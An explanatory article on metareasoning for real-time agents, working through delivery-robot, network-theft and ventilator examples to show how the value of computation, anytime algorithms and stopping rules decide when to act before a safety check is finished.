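# When an agent should act before its safety check is finished

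## What does it mean to act before a safety check is finished?

A safety check is any computation or review meant to find out whether an action would cause harm. A program that plays chess by post can take its time over a check because the board doesn't change while it computes. A real-time agent, such as a driverless car or a program that manages a live computer network, is one whose surroundings keep changing while it computes, so it can reach the last useful moment to act before its check is finished. Deciding how much checking is worth the delay is part of metareasoning, which means reasoning about which computations to run and when to stop and act.

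A delivery robot is rolling along a pavement at two metres a second, and a low, dark shape is eight metres ahead. The shape may be an empty bin bag or a child crouching over a dropped toy. The robot's camera software needs five seconds to tell the two apart with confidence. The robot needs one metre to stop, so it must start braking within three and a half seconds to avoid reaching the shape.

Every problem of this kind has the same parts. The first is a possible harm, which here is a collision with the child. The second is the set of actions open to the agent, and the robot can brake, slow down, steer round or carry on. One of these is the default action, which is what happens until the agent chooses. The robot's default is to keep rolling at two metres a second, because its wheels turn until a command stops them. The third part is the check and its delay, which is five seconds in this case.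 The last is the two errors the agent can make, a false alarm if it treats a harmless thing as dangerous and stops for a bag, or a miss if it treats a dangerous thing as harmless and drives into a child.

In the robot's case the miss is clearly the worse error, but false alarms can also do harm. Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman (1989) worked through an example from intensive care in *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources*. A 75-year-old woman suddenly has trouble breathing, and a computer assistant must recommend for or against a mechanical ventilator. If she has only mild respiratory distress, recommending the ventilator would be a false alarm, and weaning her off it may take a long time. A long hospital stay brings a high risk of death from a disease such as pneumonia. If she is in respiratory failure and nobody treats her, she may go into cardiac arrest.

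Acting before the check is finished can mean taking either the precaution or the riskier option. The robot can brake early or drive on early, and the doctors can ventilate the patient early or send them back to the ward early.

An agent usually has to choose earlier than it seems, because acting also takes time. Dean and Boddy (1988), in *An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning*, described a robot that sorts objects on a conveyor belt. A partition hides part of the belt, and someone behind it puts objects down at irregular intervals. The robot must classify each object after it clears the partition and before it reaches the end of the belt, and the longer the robot analyses an image, the more likely it is to be right. If sorting means pressing a button, the robot can spend nearly the whole interval on analysis. If it has to reach out and grasp the object, it must subtract the time this takes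 from its time for analysis. The same subtraction leaves the delivery robot with three and a half seconds instead of four.

### Why "always finish the check first" is not a neutral rule

The rule to commit to nothing until the facts are in is appealing, and it has support from an argument that decision theorists associate with the British statistician I. J. Good. The argument is that an agent should look at relevant evidence before it chooses, provided that looking takes no time or other resources. A delivery robot's check does take time. If the robot follows the rule to the letter, it never chooses to hit anything, but it keeps moving by default while it checks. It reaches the shape after four seconds, one second before the check is done.

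*Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian) defines an agent as producing an output at every time step. While the agent is still thinking, that output is a "null action", which affects the next state of the world just as any other action would. *Think Fast! Learning to Control Online Reasoning in Stochastic Environments* (Budd, Lacerda and Hawes, 2026) goes further by giving planning its own penalty and its own effects on the world. For example, a mobile robot in a radioactive area absorbs radiation while it stands and plans, in an amount that depends on where it is standing. In another example, an underwater vehicle pauses to plan in a strong current and is carried to a different place by the time it finishes.

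Whether waiting is cautious depends on what happens by default in the meantime. Suppose a software agent must ask a person before it deletes old backups. While the request is pending, the backups stay on the disk and nobody is worse off. Now suppose the same agent must ask before it halts a faulty job that is overwriting customer records. The approval procedure and the delay are the same, but the firm loses records for as long as the request is pending.

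In the doctoral dissertation *Computation and Action Under Bounded Resources*, Horvitz (1990) argued that an "optimal" recommendation is optimal only in a world where time doesn't matter. In practice, delay causes irrecoverable losses, which Horvitz attributed to competition for limited resources, the decay of a patient's physical state, and the need for independent decision makers to coordinate.

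The losses from delay can differ between the two possible states of the world. In the ventilator example, Horvitz and colleagues assumed that delay does no harm to a patient who never needed the machine. For a patient in respiratory failure, treatment loses value over time until it is no better than no treatment, at which point a correct alarm is as bad as a miss. The assumption that delay is harmless to the healthy patient is a simplification, and it does not apply in every case. A delivery robot that has stopped to check a shape blocks the pavement whatever the shape turns out to be.

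A slow check's result also describes the world as it was when the check began. If the robot analyses a single picture for five seconds, the child may have stood up and stepped sideways by the end. Dean and Boddy noted that more deliberation can make a decision worse because observations go out of date. The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, in its section *Agent Design Space*, gives the example of an agent that spends ten minutes working out what would have been the best thing to do ten minutes ago.

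"Always act at once" is not a better rule than "always finish the check first." *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* gives the example of a space probe on its final approach to a comet, with new information about the surface still coming in. Planning longer makes the landing safer, until the comet flies out of range. Both rules fail here, so the probe needs a way to choose an amount of planning in between.

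### Three ways to order checking and acting

An agent can check and then act, act while it checks, or act and leave the review for afterwards.

To check then act, the delivery robot brakes as soon as it sees the shape, stands still for the rest of the five seconds, and sets off again if the shape is a bag. Braking is already an action, but the robot delays the dangerous one, driving on, until the check is finished. It loses about five seconds for every bag on the pavement. This approach suits cases where standing still is safe and the action being checked could do lasting damage. It can also waste effort, because an agent that does all its thinking beforehand has to consider situations it may never meet. Budd and colleagues give the example of a robot in a building with doors that it cannot open. The robot does better to go and look at the door, if it can, and then plan the rest of the route,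 instead of planning in advance for every combination of open and closed doors.

The robot can also act while it checks. It slows to one metre a second when it first sees the shape, while the camera software continues its check. With the same brakes, slowing down extends the time left for a decision from three and a half seconds to about seven and a half, which is long enough to finish the check. If the shape is a bag, the robot has lost between two and three seconds. Slowing down keeps both stopping and carrying on possible for longer, without requiring a guess about what the shape is.

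Dean and Boddy designed their planner along these lines, with one process that deliberates and another, on a separate processor, that carries out the best reaction found so far when it is time to act. This design needs checks that can give a usable answer whenever they are interrupted. Budd and colleagues' radiation robot alternates between planning and acting. It stops to plan where radiation is low and drives through the worst areas without pausing. On two families of test problems, their method of learning when and where to plan did better than existing controllers, including one that does all its planning at the start.

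The remaining arrangement is to act first and review later. After a quick look, the robot steers round the shape at full speed and stores the recording, which a person watches that evening. The review comes too late to protect anyone on the pavement that afternoon, but the reviewer can correct whatever is still correctable and change how the robot behaves next time. That may be enough for a mistake such as leaving a parcel at the wrong door.

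How well each arrangement works depends on whether the action is reversible, meaning that someone can later undo its effects without unacceptable effort or loss. Braking is nearly reversible, because the robot loses a few seconds but can set off again. Hitting a child is irreversible. Many actions fall in between, and some become irreversible over time. For example, a user can restore a deleted file only until the system empties the trash folder.

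A sensible starting policy is to let reversible actions through and review them later, and to hold irreversible ones until the check is complete. This works when waiting is reversible, but waiting, the default action, may be irreversible too. A probe that plans for too long won't get another chance at the comet, and ventilating a patient an hour late can't undo a cardiac arrest. Where acting and waiting can both do permanent harm, as with the ventilator, no ordering of the steps removes the risk, and the agent has to weigh how likely each error is and how bad it would be.

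Practical systems can combine these arrangements by running a fast check and a slow one. The fast path takes little computation. On the delivery robot, it might be a distance sensor that triggers the brakes for anything solid within two metres. The slow path is more careful and may involve a larger model, another program or a person, such as a remote operator who looks at the camera picture. Passing a decision from the fast path to the slow path is called deferral. Horvitz was already studying this kind of mixture in 1990. Protos, the main program in the dissertation, combined reflex responses with slower deliberation.

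Deferral takes time too, so the robot needs something to do until the operator answers. A fallback is a prepared action, believed to be safe, for use when checking fails or runs out of time, such as pulling over to the side of the pavement and stopping. For a parked robot, the fallback is the same as the default action, but a moving robot keeps rolling by default and stops only if its designers prepared that response and something triggers it in time. Even a fallback carried out correctly can create a new hazard, for example if the robot pulls over in front of a fire exit.

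### Where the question comes from

Good also gave the problem its classic statement, by separating two kinds of rationality. Type I rationality means following decision theory, the theory of choosing the action with the best expected outcome, regardless of how much time and effort the reasoning takes. Type II rationality counts that time and effort as part of the outcome. Horvitz and colleagues credit the distinction to a 1952 paper, while Russell and Subramanian cite one from 1971. In 1968, Good applied the idea to chess programs, which have to decide how far to search before they move.

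No real machine meets the Type I standard in any complex world, because computing the best action takes time and the standard allows none. Russell and Subramanian pointed out that engineers can build a program that eventually finds the choice that would have been right when it started. They remarked that such a chess program will pick the right move but may take 10<sup>50</sup> times too long. The delivery robot that finishes its check after the collision has the same defect on a smaller scale.

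Many early artificial intelligence researchers responded by setting decision theory aside. By Horvitz's account, they respected it as a standard but thought it required too much computation for machines with limited resources, so they followed the economist Herbert Simon in looking for solutions that were good enough. Horvitz objected that in medicine and other high-stakes work, settling for less than the best solution could harm patients.

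Researchers returned to Good's idea in the late 1980s. Dean and Boddy used the term "anytime algorithms" for computations that can be interrupted at any moment and still return an answer, usually a better one the longer they have run. Horvitz and colleagues defined the expected value of computation as the improvement an agent can expect in a decision from thinking longer, minus what the agent loses by taking longer, and tested it on a model of intensive-care medicine. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald found a way to do part of the metareasoning in advance, so that a program can quickly estimate how one more computation would affect its planned action.

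Preparing in advance matters because metareasoning also takes time. An agent with three and a half seconds cannot use three of them deciding how best to use the time. Russell and Subramanian observed that choosing what to think about is often harder than the original problem. They proposed that designers look for the program that does best overall, given the machine it runs on and the situations it will meet, rather than the ideal deliberation in each case. Budd and colleagues similarly use machine learning to train a controller on many practice problems beforehand, so that consulting it on a new one takes little time. The delivery robot would have a rule such as "slow to one metre a second for any low, dark shape" in place before it leaves the depot.

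## How can an agent put a price on another second of checking?

To write a rule such as "slow down for any low, dark shape", a designer needs to know the value of another second of checking, called the value of computation. This is the expected result of the best action the agent could choose after checking, minus the expected result of the best action it could choose now, minus the loss caused by the delay. "Expected" means averaged over everything that might turn out to be true, weighted by probability.

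### An alarm on a company network

A program guarding a company's network notices a machine sending files to an unfamiliar address, which may be a routine backup or a theft. Cutting the connection costs £10,000 because it interrupts people's work. If it is a theft and the connection stays open, the company loses £100,000. The thief copies another £20,000 worth of files every second, so cutting the connection after t seconds costs £10,000 + £20,000t. After four and a half seconds, this reaches £100,000, and cutting the connection is no better than leaving it open. If it is a backup, interrupting it costs £10,000 whenever it happens.

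Let p be the program's probability that this is a theft. If the program has to choose at once, cutting the connection costs 10 and leaving it open has an expected cost of 100p, so cutting is better when p is above 0.1. The probability at which the best choice changes is called a decision threshold, usually written p\*.

Suppose the program could run a perfect check that takes t seconds, leaving the connection open while it runs. If the check finds a theft, the program cuts the connection and the cost is 10 + 20t. If it finds a backup, the program does nothing and the cost is zero. The expected cost of checking first is then p(10 + 20t).

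When p is 0.1 or more, the alternative is to cut now at a cost of 10, so the value of the check is 10 − p(10 + 20t), or 10(1 − p) − 20pt. The first term is the value of an instant answer, which would save the company a needless interruption whenever the transfer is a backup. The second term is the expected cost of the delay, which is 20p per second because waiting does damage only if there is a thief. The check is worth waiting for if t is less than (1 − p)/(2p).

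When p is below 0.1, the alternative to checking is to leave the connection open, and a check lasting t seconds is worth 90p − 20pt. Both terms are proportional to p, so the longest worthwhile check stays at 4.5 seconds as p falls.

| Probability of theft | Best choice without a check | Worth of an instant, perfect check | Price of each second | Longest worthwhile check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | Leave open | 1.8 | 0.4 | 4.5 s |
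| 0.1 | Either | 9 | 2 | 4.5 s |
| 0.3 | Cut | 7 | 6 | 1.17 s |
| 0.6 | Cut | 4 | 12 | 0.33 s |
| 0.9 | Cut | 1 | 18 | 0.06 s |

Checking before intervening is worth less when the hazard is more likely. At a probability of 0.6, the check is less likely to prevent a needless interruption than at 0.3, and the expected harm from each second of delay is twice as high. The program should therefore cut the connection before investigating an alarming sign, even though the sign may well deserve a long investigation.

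At low probabilities, the time limit is long but little is at stake. With p at 0.02, a one-second check is worth only 1.4. If the check also uses analyst time worth 2, the company does better without it.

### Checks that cannot change the choice

Real checks make mistakes. Suppose the program has a quick scan that flags 90% of thefts and also flags 15% of backups. If p is 0.6 beforehand, a flag raises it to 0.9 and a clear result lowers it to 0.15. Both figures are above the threshold, so the program cuts the connection whatever the result. The scan changes p a good deal but doesn't improve the decision, and if it takes a second, the company is 12 worse off on average.

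The same scan is useful when p is 0.3. A clear result lowers p to about 0.05, so the program can leave the connection open. An instant scan would be worth 3.25, which is less than half the worth of a perfect check because some thieves get through. The scan is worth running only if it takes less than about 0.6 seconds.

The same point applies to programs that play board games, where a computation means examining one more position. In *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control*, written around 1990 and put online in 2013, Russell gave a formula for the benefit of examining a rival to the move that currently looks best. If the best move has value α and the rival's value after the computation is x, the benefit is the average gain, where the gain is x − α if x is greater than α and zero otherwise. Russell called a position irrelevant if no change in its value could alter the choice of move,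 and derived tests that let the program skip such positions. In a short match at Othello, the program beat a standard method that searched six moves deep, winning six games to two. It examined about 76,000 positions, while its opponent examined 4.6 million.

### Russell and Wefald's formulation

Russell and Wefald gave the general version of this calculation in 1991. Schut and Wooldridge (2002), in *The Control of Reasoning in Resource-Bounded Agents*, set it out step by step. At any moment the agent can take the action that currently looks best, or run one of several computations. The net value of a computation is the utility of running it minus the utility of acting now, where utility is a number for how good an outcome is. If the agent will act as soon as the computation ends, this can be written as

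V(S) = Δ(S) − TC(|S|)

Here Δ(S) is how much better the action chosen after computation S is than the one chosen before it. |S| is how long the computation takes, and TC is the time cost of that delay. The ideal agent keeps running the computation with the highest net value until none has a positive net value, then acts.

A computation often leads to more computation instead of an action, so its value depends on what the agent might go on to compute. *Learning to select computations* (2017) defines the value of computation as the expected improvement from one computation followed by the best possible continuation, minus the cost of the whole sequence. In one of its examples, an agent decides which cities to evacuate before a tornado. Computation is worthwhile there if it costs less than it saves in evacuations and in major damage to cities where people stayed.

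Nobody can work through every possible continuation in a realistic problem, so Russell and Wefald made simplifying assumptions. They assumed that the agent knows what each action will lead to, although it may have to compute how good that outcome is. They also assumed that a given delay lowers the value of every action by the same amount. Their "meta-greedy" method compares single computations and picks the one with the highest immediate benefit. It values each computation as if the agent had to act right afterwards, which they called the single-step assumption.

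The assumption about delay fails in the network example, because each second of delay increases the loss from cutting off a thief but does not change the loss from leaving the connection open. A program that always counted a second of delay as a loss of 6, which is correct when the probability of a thief is 0.3, would allow 0.67 seconds of perfect checking when the probability is 0.6, twice as long as it should.

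The single-step assumption can cause the opposite mistake. Suppose the network program starts with p at 0.6 and can run two independent scans, each as accurate as the one above. One clear result lowers p to 0.15, and the program should still cut the connection. Two clear results lower it to 0.02, and the program should leave the connection open. A program that looks one step ahead calculates a benefit of zero for each scan and runs neither. Together, the scans have a benefit of 2.35 before subtracting the loss from delay, so they are worth running if they take no more than about a fifth of a second in total.

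Russell and Wefald showed in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* that the single-step assumption, which treats the current chance to think as the last, is "untenable in general". They used it anyway, and their Othello program soundly beat a standard one. The method in *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* makes the same assumption, so it overlooks later chances to improve the plan.

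*Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) proves that, at least when every computation has the same fixed cost, the best possible rule favours computing whenever the one-step rule does. The one-step rule can therefore stop too early, but not too late. The paper also proves that under the best rule, the average total cost of computation never exceeds the value of perfect information, which is what learning the truth for free would be worth. Designers can use this limit as an easy first test. At a theft probability of 0.6, perfect information is worth 4, so any set of scans with an expected cost above 4 is not worth running, however accurate the scans are.

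Recent work on language model agents uses the same principle more loosely. *Correct Answers, Closed Gates* (2026), which is about agents that operate computer programs through the screen, treats reasoning, using tools, gathering evidence and verifying results as activities that add to the total time and are worth doing only if they help the agent carry out the task. It also notes that for some of these, the agent may have to act in its environment to get an observation. A network program that tests the unfamiliar address by connecting to it might alert the thief, so it would have to weigh that risk when deciding whether to run the check.

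### The ventilator decision

In the network example, the program's probability of theft is known. In the ventilator case, the program that Horvitz and colleagues designed must either make its recommendation now or keep computing the probability of respiratory failure while the woman struggles to breathe. It uses a belief network, which is a model of how diseases, bodily states and measurements make one another more or less likely. Computing an exact probability from a large belief network can take a very long time, so the algorithm computes upper and lower bounds and narrows the gap between them as it runs.

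In a later version of the case, Horvitz gave the four possible outcomes utilities between 0 and 1. Leaving a patient who is not in failure off the ventilator scores 1.0, and ventilating that patient needlessly scores 0.7. Ventilating a patient in failure scores 0.4, and leaving one untreated scores 0.05. Each utility comes from imagining that a person in the situation is offered a treatment that would either end the emergency at once or kill them instantly and painlessly. The utility is 1 minus the highest chance of death they would accept. A utility of 0.7 therefore means that needless ventilation is as bad as a 30% chance of death.

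Using the ventilator gains 0.35 if the patient is in failure and loses 0.3 if not. The expected gain and loss are equal when the probability of failure is 0.3/(0.3 + 0.35), or about 0.46. Above this threshold, p\*, the program should recommend the ventilator.

The threshold for recommending the ventilator rises while the program computes, because treatment for respiratory failure loses value with delay. If the treatment's utility has fallen from 0.4 to 0.2, the ventilator gains only 0.15 for a patient in failure but still loses 0.3 for anyone else, and the threshold rises to 0.67. When the utility reaches 0.05, the threshold is 1 and the ventilator is never worth recommending. A patient with a 55% probability of failure should go on the ventilator at the start but not once the threshold has passed 0.55, even if the program has no new information about her, because the harm from a needless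 ventilator stays the same while the benefit of treatment shrinks. In the network example, the threshold for cutting the connection rises from 0.1 to 0.17 after two seconds and to 0.5 after four. A slow check can therefore remove the reason to intervene, and a program that kept its original threshold would intervene too readily when it was late.

To decide whether to keep computing, the program needs to estimate what the finished computation would be worth. Horvitz and colleagues wrote φ for the probability that the program would report if it had time to finish. Until then it has only a spread of possible values for φ, and if it must act at once it should act on their average. The expected value of perfect computation is the gain from learning φ instantly. It equals the utility of the best action given each possible φ, averaged according to how likely each φ is, minus the utility of the best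 action available now.

Suppose the bounds on φ are 0.2 and 0.8, with every value in between equally likely. The average, 0.5, is above the threshold of 0.46, so the best immediate choice is to ventilate, with an expected utility of 0.55. A value of φ below 0.46 would reverse that choice. With Horvitz's utilities, the expected value of perfect computation is about 0.037, or as much as avoiding a 3.7% chance of death. Learning the patient's true condition would be worth more, 0.15, because even a finished computation gives only a probability. If the bounds were 0.5 and 0.8, perfect computation would be worth nothing, since ventilating would be the better choice at every value in that range.

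No real computer finishes instantly, so the program has to estimate what a limited amount of further computing would achieve, which depends on how quickly the bounds tighten. Horvitz and colleagues measured this on a 37-variable belief network for intensive care. Their algorithm breaks the calculation into many smaller problems and starts with the ones it estimates will tighten the bounds most. On a computer of the time, the gap between the bounds typically halved about every 36 seconds.

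This is enough to estimate the value of the next 36 seconds of checking for a patient whose bounds are 0.2 and 0.8. Halving the gap would be worth about 0.013 if it took no time. Because it takes 36 seconds, it is worth doing only if the utility of ventilating a patient in failure falls by less than about 0.04 in that time. Horvitz found it useful to ask an intensive-care physician for such losses in micromorts per second. A micromort is a one-in-a-million chance of immediate, painless death. The break-even rate here is roughly 1,100 micromorts per second.

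Horvitz and colleagues found that, in their sample cases, the evidence could cross the threshold well before the computation finished, and that the early part of a run could provide a large fraction of the value of perfect computation. They called these results preliminary.

In one of Horvitz's later tests, a program called Protos was given the case of a patient with very low blood pressure, a racing heart and too little oxygen in the blood. The cause was either a failing heart or a loss of fluid, and the treatment for one can kill a patient who has the other. Protos stopped after nine seconds, having solved one of 108 subproblems, and recommended treating the loss of fluid. That recommendation was worth 0.72. The full analysis would have led to the same treatment after 865 seconds, but the delay would have reduced its value to 0.66.

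The size of this gain is weak evidence of what the method would achieve in real hospitals. Horvitz acknowledged assuming higher stakes and faster losses than most medical cases involve, because the available belief networks were too small to test the method under realistic time pressure. The case still shows that most of a computation can be irrelevant to the choice it was meant to settle.

### When harms and delays have no common scale

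All these calculations treat interrupted work, stolen files and lost seconds as amounts of the same thing, which many people would dispute. If the files are patients' medical records, for example, it may be impossible to say how many interrupted backups are as bad as one theft.

Sometimes an agent can compare harms on a common scale without putting a price on life. In the ventilator case, treatment and delay can both kill, so Horvitz could express the harm of each as a risk of death. The gamble also covers harms short of death, such as a long hospital stay, but only if people can give sensible answers to questions about imaginary treatments.

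Where no such scale exists, a designer may still need only a rough comparison. Suppose cutting the connection costs I and each second of delay adds d when the theft is real. Above the threshold, the longest perfect check worth running lasts (I/d) × (1 − p)/p seconds. At a theft probability of 0.6, a one-second check is worthwhile only if delay costs less than 6.67 per second, compared with the 20 assumed earlier. The company can therefore decide whether to run the check by judging whether a second of theft costs more or less than two-thirds of the cost of an interruption, without naming an exact price.

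Trying very different costs also shows which conclusions depend on them. Suppose the cost of cutting stays at 10 and cutting becomes useless at 4.5 seconds, while the full loss from a theft is 50, 100 or 1,000. The threshold probability for cutting is then 0.2, 0.1 or 0.01, respectively. At a theft probability of 0.3, the longest worthwhile check is 2.6, 1.17 or 0.11 seconds. At 0.6, it is 0.75, 0.33 or 0.03 seconds.

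The number of seconds depends heavily on the costs, so a designer who needs an exact time limit has to judge how bad a theft would be. But for every one of these costs, a more likely theft leaves less time for checking once p is above the threshold. A check is worthless if it can't change the choice or if it ends after intervening has stopped helping. The link between more likely hazards and shorter checks depends on delay being harmful mainly when the hazard is real. It can fail if the agent changes its default action during the check, for example by cutting the connection first.

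Some people won't accept certain risks for any saving. Horvitz used a model by the decision analyst Ronald Howard that allows for this. In the model, people put a constant price on each unit of risk when the risk of death is small, below about one in a thousand. As the risk grows, the price rises faster, and beyond some maximum, they won't accept the risk for any amount of money.

A hard limit changes which checks are worth running. Suppose the company lets the program leave the connection open only if the probability of theft, p, is at most 0.01. If p starts at 0.3, one clear scan lowers it to about 0.05. That would justify leaving the connection open if only expected cost mattered, but it exceeds the limit, so a single scan is now worth nothing. Two clear scans lower p to about 0.006, which is within the limit. The limit can also make strong checks more valuable. If p starts at 0.05 and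 there is no limit, the program would leave the connection open without checking, and an instant, perfect check is worth 4.5. Under the limit, it would have to cut the connection if it didn't check, so the same check is worth 9.5.

The limit must also cover the time spent checking, or the program could avoid it by checking forever with the connection open. If a thief could reach the medical records after two seconds, the company might forbid any check longer than two seconds unless p is already at or below 0.01. The program would first rule out every action and check that breaks the limit, then use the value of computation to choose among the rest.

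A limit on the risk of each decision does not work when every option exceeds it. If the company accepted no more than a 1% risk of death, the limit would rule out both choices about the ventilator, and the doctors would have to compare the risks after all. Such a limit can also allow a lot of harm in total. A program that leaves a thousand connections open a day, each with a theft probability just under 0.01, will let through about ten thefts a day. To prevent that, the company would have to limit the day's total risk and decide how much of it each connection may use.

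## When should an agent stop checking?

A safety check usually consists of many small computations, and after each one the agent can stop or continue. The agent can make any one of these choices using the value of computation. To plan the whole series of choices, a designer also needs to know what result the check would return if the agent stopped it early, and how much a little more time would probably improve that result.

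### Checks that can be interrupted and checks that can't

*Real-Time Robot Deliberation by Compilation and Monitoring of Anytime Algorithms* (Zilberstein, 1994) divides anytime algorithms, which give better answers when they have more time, into two types. An interruptible algorithm returns an answer whenever someone stops it. A contract algorithm has to be told how much time it has before it starts, and it may return nothing useful if it stops early.

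An interruptible version of the delivery robot's camera software might compare the dark shape with one stored picture after another, updating its estimate of the probability that the shape is a child. A contract version might choose the sharpest resolution it can process in five seconds and produce its only estimate at the end. If the robot needs an answer after three and a half seconds, the contract version has none. Engineers still write contract algorithms because they are often easier to design and maintain, as *Scheduling Contract Algorithms on Multiple Processors* (Bernstein, Perkins and colleagues, 2002) points out.

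A performance profile describes how the quality of an algorithm's answer depends on how long it has run. For a contract algorithm, it gives the quality for each length of contract. Zilberstein listed three useful measures of quality: how certain the answer is to be right, how close it is to the exact answer, and how detailed it is. Quality also depends on the input, so Zilberstein drew a separate curve for each level of input quality. The robot's camera software would have a lower curve with a dirty lens than with a clean one.

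An agent that doesn't know its deadline can still use a contract algorithm. It runs the algorithm repeatedly, with time limits of 1, 2, 4, 8 seconds and so on, and when time runs out it uses the result of the longest run it has finished. The worst moment for an interruption is just before a run ends, when the agent has spent the time but doesn't yet have the result.

| Contract now running | Ends at | Longest contract already finished | Time passed ÷ longest finished contract, just before the end |
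|---|---|---|---|
| 2 s | 3 s | 1 s | 3 |
| 4 s | 7 s | 2 s | 3.5 |
| 8 s | 15 s | 4 s | 3.75 |
| 16 s | 31 s | 8 s | 3.88 |

The ratio approaches four but never reaches it, so after the first second the agent always has a result from a contract at least a quarter as long as the elapsed time. Doubling is also the best rate of growth. If each contract is r times as long as the one before, the ratio approaches r²/(r − 1), which is 4 when r is 2 and 4.5 when r is 1.5 or 3.

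Zilberstein et al. proved in *Real-Time Problem-Solving with Contract Algorithms* that no other sequence on a single processor can beat a factor of four. They also showed how to choose a better sequence when the agent knows how likely each deadline is. Bernstein and colleagues found that with m processors, the best possible factor is (m + 1)<sup>(m+1)/m</sup>/m, which is about 2.6 for two processors and 1.4 for ten.

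The factor of four applies to time, and its effect on the quality of the answer depends on the performance profile. If a check is nearly as good after two seconds as after eight, the agent loses little. If the check needs at least five seconds to be useful, the first contract long enough is the eight-second one, which ends fifteen seconds after the start. An agent that knows its deadline should skip the sequence and give the check all the available time in one contract.

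### When to look at progress

An agent can stop an interruptible algorithm at any time, but it has to decide when. The simplest approach is to fix the running time beforehand, using the algorithm's average performance profile. Zilberstein called this passive monitoring and noted that it can be ideal if nothing about the algorithm or the world is uncertain. Otherwise the agent can do better by checking the algorithm's progress as it runs.

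Looking can itself take time, for example if the agent has to pause the algorithm to measure the quality of its answer. Hansen and Zilberstein (2001), in *Monitoring and control of anytime algorithms*, treated looking and stopping as one problem. Their method starts from records of earlier runs, which give the probability that an answer of quality q will have quality q′ after another Δt seconds. Let U(q, t) be the worth of acting at time t on an answer of quality q, and let C be the cost of a look. The best the agent can expect from quality q at time t is then

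V(q, t) = the largest, over all choices of Δt, of E[U(q′, t + Δt)] and E[V(q′, t + Δt)] − C

where E stands for the average over the possible values of q′. The expression with U covers running for Δt more seconds and then acting without a look. The one with V covers running for Δt seconds, looking, and then choosing again. A computer can fill in V by starting at the latest possible time, where the agent has to act, and working backwards. This procedure is a form of dynamic programming, and its result is a table that lists what to do for every quality and time.

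Suppose a robot has found a route that takes 60 seconds to drive. A shorter route, through a narrow gap, takes 40 seconds. The planner may run for at most ten seconds, and in each five seconds it has a 50% chance of finding the gap if it hasn't already. Planning for five seconds and then driving takes 55 seconds on average, and so does planning for ten. If the robot checks after five seconds whether the planner has found the gap, and continues planning only if it hasn't, the average is 52.5 seconds plus the time the check takes. The check is therefore worthwhile if it takes less than 2.5 seconds.

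### What is different about a safety check

A route planner can measure the length of each route it finds and keep the best one, so its answer never gets worse. Bernstein and colleagues assumed the same of every algorithm in their proofs. But a safety check can go from "safe" to "dangerous" and back, and the agent can't keep the best verdict because it doesn't know which one is right. Longer checks may still be more reliable on average, which is enough to build a performance profile from averages. But in a single run, the agent may have the right verdict after four seconds and the wrong one after eight.

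The agent should estimate the probability that the action is safe and update it with each new result, instead of trusting the latest verdict. Its certainty can then fall as well as rise during a check. A fall doesn't mean the check is faulty, since the agent may have been too sure before.

Safety checks also often provide most of their value at the end. Suppose the network program initially puts the probability of theft at 0.3 and searches the outgoing files for a confidential record. A thief's transfer contains exactly one such record among 1,000 files, with every position equally likely, and a backup contains none. If the program finds the record in the tenth file, it can stop, because the remaining 990 files cannot change the result. If it has searched 500 files and found nothing, the probability of theft is still 0.18. Even if delay did no harm, leaving the connection open would become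 the better choice only after the program had searched 741 files without finding the record. Under the rule that p may not exceed 0.01, it would have to search 977.

An agent can thus stop this kind of check early to raise an alarm, but usually not to declare the transfer safe. A mathematical proof of safety is a more extreme case. A proof that a robot arm can never hit the person beside it has to cover every position of the arm, and a proof that covers half of them doesn't rule out a collision in the rest. The profile stays flat until the proof is complete and then jumps, so an agent that judges the check by its recent progress will give up too soon.

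### Two tests can be worth more than twice one test

Suppose the network program has a test that takes half a second, catches 90% of thefts and clears 80% of backups. The probability of theft is 0.3, and the penalties are as before: 10 for cutting the connection, 100 for missing a theft and 20 for each second before the program cuts off a thief.

The loss from cutting at once is 10, and the expected loss from running one test and then acting on it is 9.8. Alarms account for 6.8 of this, because after an alarm the program either cuts off a thief half a second late or interrupts a backup. The other 3 comes from the 3% of cases in which the test misses a thief.

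The program can also decide after the first result whether to test again. The table assumes that the errors in the two tests are independent.

| Results so far | Probability of theft | Threshold for cutting | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.10 | Test |
| Alarm | 0.66 | 0.11 | Cut |
| Clear | 0.05 | 0.11 | Test again |
| Clear, then alarm | 0.19 | 0.125 | Cut |
| Clear, then clear | 0.007 | 0.125 | Leave open |

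After an alarm, the program should stop testing and cut the connection. Even if a second test came back clear, the probability of theft would be 0.19, still above the threshold, so the test would only give a thief another half-second. After a clear result, the program should test again, because a second test can change the choice and catches most of the thefts the first one missed. The expected loss under this policy is 9.03.

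A program that looks only one step ahead calculates the value of the first test as 0.2, the difference between a loss of 10 from cutting the connection at once and a loss of 9.8 from testing once and then deciding. The test is really worth 0.97 because it makes a second test possible. This error changes the program's decision if each test also uses computing time worth 0.5. Testing once and then deciding now gives a loss of 10.3, so the program cuts the connection without testing, even though the two-test policy would reduce the loss to about 9.83. Dynamic programming finds the two-test policy because it calculates the value of the second test before that of the first.

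More tests would help a little. Running a third test when the first is clear and the second raises an alarm would reduce the expected loss to 8.57. All these gains depend on the tests making independent errors. If the second test examines the same data in the same way and always repeats the first answer, the expected loss goes back to 9.8.

For longer series of tests, *Learning to select computations* offers a compromise between looking one step ahead and working through every possible continuation. A computation's value lies between the value it would have as the last step before acting and the value of perfect information (0.2 and 7 in the network example). The method estimates it as a weighted average of the two, minus a penalty for computing, and learns the weights from practice. In one experiment, an agent could sample evidence up to 29 times before predicting one of two outcomes. Where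 more than one sample was worthwhile, the learned rule did 20.3% better on average than the one-step rule. When the penalty per sample was small, the best estimate gave heavy weight to the value of perfect information. When the penalty was large, the one-step estimate alone was sufficient.

### Deadlines that nobody knows in advance

In the network example, the harm from delay grows steadily. Often an agent instead faces a sudden cut-off at a time it can't predict. Suppose an agent has to report whether a software patch is safe before a maintenance window closes, and one more test would show for certain whether it is. If missing the window is as bad as giving the wrong verdict, the agent should run the test only if its current verdict is more likely to be wrong than the window is to close during the test.

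Early in the night, when the window has a 2% chance of closing during a test, the agent should keep testing until it is 98% sure. Later, when that chance has risen to 30%, it should report as soon as it is 70% sure. Frazier and Yu (2008) proved more generally that, for many kinds of uncertain deadline, the best policy is to require less evidence as time passes.

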